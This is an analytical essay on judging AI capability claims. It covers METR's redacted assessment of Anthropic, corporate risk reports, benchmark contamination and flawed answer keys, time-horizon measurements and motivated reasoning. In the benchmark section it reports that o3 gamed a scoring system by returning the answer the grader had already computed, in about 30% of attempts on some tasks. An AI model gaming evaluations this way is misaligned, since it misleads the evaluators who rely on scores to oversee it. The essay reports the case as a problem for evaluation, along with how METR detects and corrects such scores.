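Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. A table in the assessment lists the redacted subjects, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

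Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, gave the same reason publicly and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had already explained in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that some information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show evaluators the evidence and have them publish reasoned conclusions.

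There is a serious reason to withhold such details. If Anthropic explained how it had doubled its pace, competitors might double theirs, which people worried about the pace of AI want to avoid. But the same reason could also justify withholding a number that weakened METR's conclusion or embarrassed the company, and outsiders have only METR's word that this didn't happen.

Redactions don't always remove this much important information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. Trade secrets probably matter less for assessing that risk than for assessing how quickly a company is improving its models.

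Readers who rely on METR's judgment also need to know how independent it is. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. METR meets the financial part, but any evaluator of this kind depends on the company for future access.

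Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

### The public and private versions of a risk report

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what the company had written privately. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) cites two statements from the 186-page public version of the company's risk report: Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products and systems, and AI had made internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

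The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

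Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, and the company had some basis for favouring a low figure. But readers wouldn't have guessed from it that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. A sceptic who expected the company to exaggerate would have been wrong, because its wording leaned towards understatement.

The August and November statements also make different comparisons. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared model progress with an earlier period. Suppose the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). That estimate is slightly too low because it ignores any help AI already gave in the earlier period. Still, progress can be twice as fast as before but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

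In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated, with scores too near the maximum to separate the top models.

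An earlier review by METR shows that a company's conclusion can be right even when its report gives readers good reason to doubt it. METR examined Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The argument relied on a staff survey. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

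### Google's report of no significant speed-up

While METR was still working, Google DeepMind published the opposite result about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in one heading that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and in another that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that the new model scored above the trend. Google attributed the higher score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

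The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different companies and different measures. One laboratory may have got more out of its agents than the other. But people on each side of the disagreement about AI research can quote a result that supports them, and outsiders can't examine either Google's internal index or Anthropic's redacted data.

Google's message also soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Only Google has the data to tell whether AI was helping with many steps in October without yet changing the overall pace, or whether things changed in the following weeks.

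### Withheld methods and anonymous testimony

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, reports that while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

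Members of the public could not test any of this, but they soon had evidence from outside the companies. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The agency sells no AI models, but the US government had briefed it, so its confirmation is not entirely independent of Washington's concern.

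The confirmation is still strong evidence that the weaknesses exist. Outsiders can learn less from it about how much the researchers helped the models or how much computing the search took, which people would argue about when judging what the models can do. It also doesn't support the most alarming interpretations. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit.

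Axios published much weaker evidence in November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. Neither the story nor the companies' spokespeople gave test scores or other measurements of those models. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

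Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, but their accounts aren't independent, because colleagues see the same demonstrations and hear the same rumours. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. The testimony is good evidence that many insiders are alarmed, and some evidence that the unreleased models are better, which METR's look at internal benchmark scores also suggests. It doesn't show how much better they are, partly because "far more powerful" is vague.

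Part of what the sources described left a public record. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof without having access to the model or trusting the company, but they can't tell from the proof alone which model produced it.

### How one announcement can push two readers apart

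When outsiders can't check a company's claim, how much they believe it depends on how much they trust the company.

In a simple model, a company is either careful or promotional. A careful company announces a result with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. A promotional company announces it with probability 0.9 either way. Reader A gives a particular result a 0.5 chance of being true and the company a 0.8 chance of being careful. Reader B puts these chances at 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. Before the announcement, both readers treat the company's type as independent of whether the result is true.

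Both readers expect an announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim is true. If it is false, the chance of an announcement is

- for A: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22
- for B: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.73

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The announcement's ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.22, or about 4.1, for reader A and 0.9 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.2, for reader B. Each reader multiplies their earlier odds that the claim is true by their own ratio to get their new odds.

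| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim before the announcement | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Belief after the announcement | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Trust that the company is careful, before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Trust after the announcement | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Belief after further evidence that both accept | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The announcement widens the gap between the readers from 0.40 to 0.68. A and B both follow the rules of probability exactly, although psychologists often attribute this kind of polarisation to bias. B's trust in the company falls sharply because B thought the claim was probably false, and a promotional company is far more likely than a careful one to announce something false. B will therefore give even less weight to the company's next announcement.

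The last row shows the effect of evidence that both readers accept and that is 20 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. This might be a test by a body they both trust. The gap shrinks to 0.26, and B moves much further than A, who mostly believed the claim already.

Reactions to METR's assessment followed a similar pattern. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because he had long taken the insiders' warnings at face value, and he was surprised that others were surprised. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, although Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before the assessment. People who gave that estimate little weight had more to learn from METR's assessment than people who trusted it.

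In this example, a company can't gain B's trust by making true announcements. Even if B became certain that the claim was true, B's trust would only return to 0.20, because both types of company announce true results equally often. B would learn more from a company that looked for a result and reported that it wasn't there. If B found out that the company had investigated and made no announcement, B's trust would rise from 0.20 to 0.68. Outsiders rarely hear about investigations that end without an announcement, which is a good reason for companies to publish findings like Google's.

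### "The company profits from the claim, so ignore it"

Many sceptics think the calculation is unnecessary. They argue that AI companies make money when people believe their models are powerful, so outsiders should ignore what the companies say about those models. The argument depends on three premises: that the company gains when people believe its claim, that a company will make a claim it gains from whether or not the claim is true, and that an announcement the company would have made anyway is not evidence.

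If a company is as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, sceptics are right that its announcement gives them no reason to change their belief in the claim. But this doesn't justify treating the announcement as a sign that the claim is false, or ignoring other people's evidence for it.

It is often unclear whether a company benefits from what it says about its own models. Anthropic has a reason to tell customers that its models are improving quickly, and a reason to tell regulators that its research hasn't reached a worrying speed. When METR compared the company's private and public figures, it found that Anthropic had leaned towards the lower one. Google was hardly boasting when it reported no significant speed-up, but reporting rapid acceleration would have increased the pressure for more safeguards. An admission is strong evidence only if it harms the company on balance,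 and warnings that a product is dangerously capable may also attract customers. METR's complaint about the redactions is a clearer example of a statement against the speaker's interest, because METR had something to lose by making it and no obvious way to benefit.

Agreement between rivals has a similar weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and each normally benefits from exposing the other's exaggerations, so their joint statement is stronger evidence than a statement from one company would have been. But a company's support for a rival's claim is most convincing when only the rival benefits. Both companies benefit if the world believes that AI can break cryptography, so their agreement couldn't have settled the matter without the British agency.

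Companies have a legal reason to avoid false claims, even profitable ones. On 10 November Anthropic amended the securities filing for its sale of shares to state that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in such a filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so inventing a fact is risky. However, Anthropic wrote that it based this judgment on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. An honest forecast that turns out wrong is much harder to sue over. Companies also fill these filings with warnings to protect themselves, so the threat of a lawsuit does more to discourage hiding a danger than overstating one.

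Some false claims are more likely to be exposed than others. Once someone publishes the cryptographic methods, specialists can try them, and if the two companies had made up the weakness, they would have misled the US government as well as their customers. An inflated estimate of research speed might never be discovered, because no outsider can rerun Anthropic's past year without AI, and if progress slows later, the company can say that conditions changed. The cryptography announcement therefore deserved more belief when it appeared than an unsupported claim about research speed would have, even though the same companies stood to profit from both.

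## Why benchmark scores do not end the argument

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks under the same scoring rule, and anyone can compare the results. But readers still have to trust whoever chose the tasks, wrote the answers, ran the models and decided which scores to publish, and people dispute each of these steps.

### Do the tasks measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. It gets credit only if the change passes all the hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken.

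A score on this test measures how often a model's code passes a project's tests, though people often read it as the share of real programming problems the model can solve. The people who maintain a project also want readable code that fits the rest of it. In early 2026 METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for how often they reject human work. So a pass is good evidence that the model can fix a described bug, but weak evidence that a project could use the fix as it stands.

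### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A perfect system will then score about 90%, because its correct answers to those questions will be marked wrong. A system that scores 88% seems to have missed about one question in eight, but it got about 98% of the correctly keyed questions right (0.88 ÷ 0.90). A score of 96% would be suspicious, because the system would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key.

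Small gaps between models are also hard to interpret. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 89% is

√(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2 points. So a gap between 88% and 90% is about one standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Comparing the models question by question gives a more precise answer, but companies rarely publish the data for it.

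The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam* in 2025, and its answer key has had serious problems. They wanted a harder test because models already scored over 90% on popular ones such as MMLU, according to the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the 2,500 questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

The makers accepted only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. This kept the exam hard, but it also raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models correctly answer 80% of all submissions. Out of 100 submissions, the filter keeps 19 of the 95 questions with correct keys. It also keeps nearly all of the 5 with wrong keys, because a correct answer to one of those is marked wrong. About a fifth of the accepted questions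 then have wrong keys.

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers. The exam's makers later reviewed a similar group of questions and put the figure at about 18%. They have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on this version in October 2026.

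The best score on the exam's full question set was 8% in early 2025, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Errors in the answer key can't explain the rise, because they mostly lower scores. A better reason for doubt is that the models may have seen the answers, since the questions are public.

### SWE-bench Verified and contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI gave contamination and bad marking as its two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

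OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one case the hidden tests required a function name, "get_annotation", that did not appear in the bug report. In another, the description covered one bug while the tests covered three.

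Those 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. That is close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the top systems. Readers who assumed the maximum was 100% would have thought there was plenty of room for improvement.

The first evidence of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the problem description didn't mention, yet the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. In one case, Gemini did so given only the problem's ID.

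OpenAI had a motive to retire the test, because a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 80.9%. But it published examples that anyone can examine, including one from its own model. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI didn't establish how many points contamination had added to any model's score. Its examples came from a deliberate search for the worst cases, so they prove that the models had seen some answers, but not that most of their successes came from memory.

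### Who runs the test, and how

Unpublished questions prevent most contamination, provided that the test's makers keep them secret. Epoch AI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in 2024. That December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and it prepared 50 more whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

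When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. There were innocent explanations for the low score, though it seemed to confirm the critics' suspicions. OpenAI had probably used more computing power per problem, Epoch had used a different selection of problems, and the public o3 was a different model from the one announced in December. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. The arrangement still undermined the test, because the advantage of keeping a test secret is that people don't have to take the company's word.

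Elicitation matters even when no money is involved. In February 2026, Epoch significantly upgraded the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified, so models tested earlier may have scored lower than they would have with the new software.

Models can also pass a test without doing the task. In 2025 METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. In one attempt, o3 found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and returned it. METR caught o3 exploiting the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one group of research-engineering tasks. An evaluator who looks only at the final score won't notice this. METR now searches its records for such cases, has several people review the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores.

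### Which score gets published

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The model in second place was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena complained that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

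Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. A company that does this and publishes only the best result benefits from luck as well as quality. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. LMArena replied that any developer could test versions privately, and that there is nothing wrong with choosing the one people like best. That is a fair defence of testing many versions, but it doesn't excuse advertising the rating of a version the public can't download.

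### Failures are disputed too

Sceptics also cite results, and these have met the same kinds of objection. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared that point, and giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help.

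Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude Opus as a co-author, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so models should not have been marked wrong for failing them. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks needs 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, which was more than the models could write out. They succeeded when Lawsen asked for a program to generate the moves instead. Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it, but the point about unsolvable puzzles was right.

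*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, July 2025) repeated the experiments to address both complaints. When the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models easily solved very large ones. But the models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, so the length limit did not fully explain the failures.

Part of the collapse may be ordinary unreliability. A system that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will complete the 255 moves for eight disks without error in about 28% of attempts, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks in about 0.6%. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the system is no worse at any single move. Unreliability doesn't explain Apple's most interesting finding, that the models wrote less reasoning on the harder puzzles.

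### How METR measures time horizons

Most benchmarks give a percentage that means little outside the test. METR's time horizon instead expresses the result in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then gives the AI model a set of tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

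P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ),

where t is the time a human takes and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the chance reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long. This is why the 80% horizon is so much shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much sooner. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

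The people METR timed were also new to the code, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues checked this on a few real repairs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. A task that METR counts as two hours might therefore take an expert on that project less than half an hour.

### How precise are the horizons?

METR's time-horizon estimates have wide intervals. Its best estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, cites an estimate of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A few months later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours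 and advised against taking the number literally.

The intervals grew because the best models were passing nearly every task. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, up from 170, but only 31 took a human eight hours or more. When a model passes most of those, a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the estimate a long way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours.

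Statisticians and amateurs have rechecked METR's method. Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extrapolations from the early part of METR's graph are based partly on these easier gains.

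ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) examined the times humans took to complete tasks, which METR treats as exact. Counting the people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole graph up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope, for example if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

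Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the more basic objection that the tasks are unrealistic, yet people use the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR largely agrees that its tasks are unrealistic. It warns that they are cleaner than paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

### The November 2026 figures

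METR's 20 November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Going from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months is one doubling every 4.2 months, so the faster 3.6-month figure is plausible but depends on which models and tasks one includes. In January, Cotra had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, which already allowed for the possibility that progress had sped up.

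METR's staff still found none of the AI's work on evaluation design useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in this area within a year. Skeptics can cite the lack of useful work, while those more impressed by AI can cite the improvement.

The biggest discrepancy is with companies' internal work. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which was 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own tasks. Naam discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks can't be done by anyone, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but nobody has published how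 many there are.

### Developers who were slower with AI

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems because it measures the effect on real work. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer with AI but believed they were 20% faster. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

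Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts surveyed by METR expected a cut of nearly 40%. The developers took longer with AI, and the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

The developers in the trial knew their projects unusually well and had little to gain from AI that lacked that knowledge, so the trial didn't show that AI slows programmers in general. People also kept quoting it as if it applied to later models.

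METR repeated the study with newer tools from late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

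METR believes that recent models speed developers up materially and that the raw data understate the effect. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI on tasks they expected it to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to define how long they spent on one task. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable.

METR's explanation is reasonable, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial gave good reason to doubt this. The safest reading is that the slowdown of early 2025 had probably disappeared by the end of that year, but the size of any speed-up was unknown.

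### "Benchmarks are flawed, so the capability is unproven"

Contamination, cheating and selective reporting can produce high scores in models that lack the ability being tested. Wrong answer keys, overly strict tests and poor elicitation lower scores, so a flawed benchmark may just as well understate what a model can do. Many sceptics dismiss benchmark evidence altogether because of these faults, but that conclusion would follow only if the faults inflated scores.

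People who trust the scores usually reply that many tests with different flaws agree. Leaked answers can't explain success on new problems, and a company can't pick its best result from a test that an outside evaluator ran. If the tests went wrong for different reasons, they would be unlikely to all go wrong in the same direction.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the tests' faults are independent. Suppose a model passes each of five tests with probability 0.9 if it has the ability and 0.3 if it doesn't. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so five independent passes have a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243, which is strong evidence that the model has the ability. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that all five tests share a fault that lets any model pass. The probability of five passes becomes 0.67 with the ability and 0.20 without it, and the ratio falls to about 3.3. Adding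 more tests with the same possible fault could never raise it above 5.

One plausible shared fault is that the benchmarks favour a narrow range of technical work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, but noted that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have focused their training. Epoch's index of security benchmarks has a similar bias towards exploits. Agreement among these tests is strong evidence about checkable technical work but much weaker evidence about anything else.

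Tests without that fault give lower scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led Epoch's general index. Human judges may be harsher on work they know came from a machine, which is one argument for blind contests. But the result agrees with METR's findings on judgment and with OpenAI's internal figures, and the three organisations used different tasks and graders.

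The sceptics' argument fails against the claim that frontier models can complete long, well-specified technical tasks. Too many tests support that claim, and so do the solutions to open mathematical problems, which don't depend on a benchmark. The argument is much stronger against the claim that the same models can do a researcher's or an analyst's whole job. People who make that claim need evidence from that kind of work, and a higher score on another programming test won't provide it. Sceptics need to name in advance a test they would accept, because if they reject each one after a model passes it, they are judging the test by its result.

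## Motivated reasoning and the explanations that compete with it

A sceptic who rejects every test after a model passes it may be protecting a conclusion, and so may an enthusiast who blames every failure on bad prompting. Each side often accuses the other of this. Psychologists have good evidence that people reason this way, but many of the signs taken as proof of it also appear in people who weigh evidence fairly.

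### What counts as motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence differently because one wants a particular conclusion to be true. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished this desire from the wish to be accurate, which leads people to rely on the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate. People who want a certain answer rely on those most likely to produce it, but they can believe it only if they find a justification that seems reasonable. Such justifications are easy to find in arguments about AI, because people can find a flaw in nearly every benchmark and excuse nearly every failure.

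Inexperience, indifference and distrust can all look like motivated reasoning from outside. Someone who has only used a free chatbot may not know what a paid agent can do, and someone who skims the headlines may not care enough to find out. A person who discounts a company's unverifiable figures may have good reason to distrust the company. A demonstration, a reason to pay attention or an independent test could change these people's minds, whereas someone with a strong motive to keep their view will tend to find fault with all three.

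One test for motivated reasoning is whether a person would have accepted the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. Many sceptics quote METR's trial of 16 developers, who were slower with AI, but some of them dismiss METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace. If they dismiss it because they think METR is unreliable, they should stop quoting the trial. They may have a better reason, such as the redactions in the Anthropic assessment, so the inconsistency is only a reason to suspect motivated reasoning.

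### The capital punishment experiment

Much of the later research starts from an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong opinions on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students saw each study's result first, then a description of its method with criticisms, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

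Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that didn't. Supporters gave the first study an average of 1.5 for quality and the second −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Supporters reported that the evidence had moved them 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported that it had moved them 1.7 points further against it.

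Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got very similar ratings. But they think the original experiment doesn't show that evidence drives people apart. The students in 1979 had judged for themselves how much their opinions changed. Several researchers have since measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence, and none found that the groups moved apart. The original experiment also had no control group, because every student received the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had received.

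The 1979 data already contained a hint of this. Right after reading only the result of the study that found deterrence, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.3 points towards it, and opponents 0.4 points. The groups reported moving in opposite directions only after they had read the details and criticisms.

Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, generalised this into the hypothesis that people on both sides change their views in the same direction when they see the same evidence, so the gap between them stays about the same. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had found that genuine polarisation happens but is infrequent. They distinguished it from cases in which people who began neutral settled on a moderate position.

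The biased ratings have held up better. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and work harder to refute them, and so judge them weaker. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same with arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Their participants also sought out their own side's arguments when given a choice. Taber and Lodge did find that attitudes became more extreme, especially among people who held the strongest views at the start. Their experiments may be a better guide to how people follow AI than those in which everybody reads the same two pages, because people choose what they read about AI.

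### Numeracy and backfire

Two later findings made the picture look much worse, and neither has held up well.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked 1,111 Americans to read a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream appears to work because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

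People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get a welcome answer right than an unwelcome one, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. The researchers' explanation was that numerate people check the arithmetic only when their first impression is unwelcome. If that were generally true, disputes about AI might be worst among the people best able to read the evidence.

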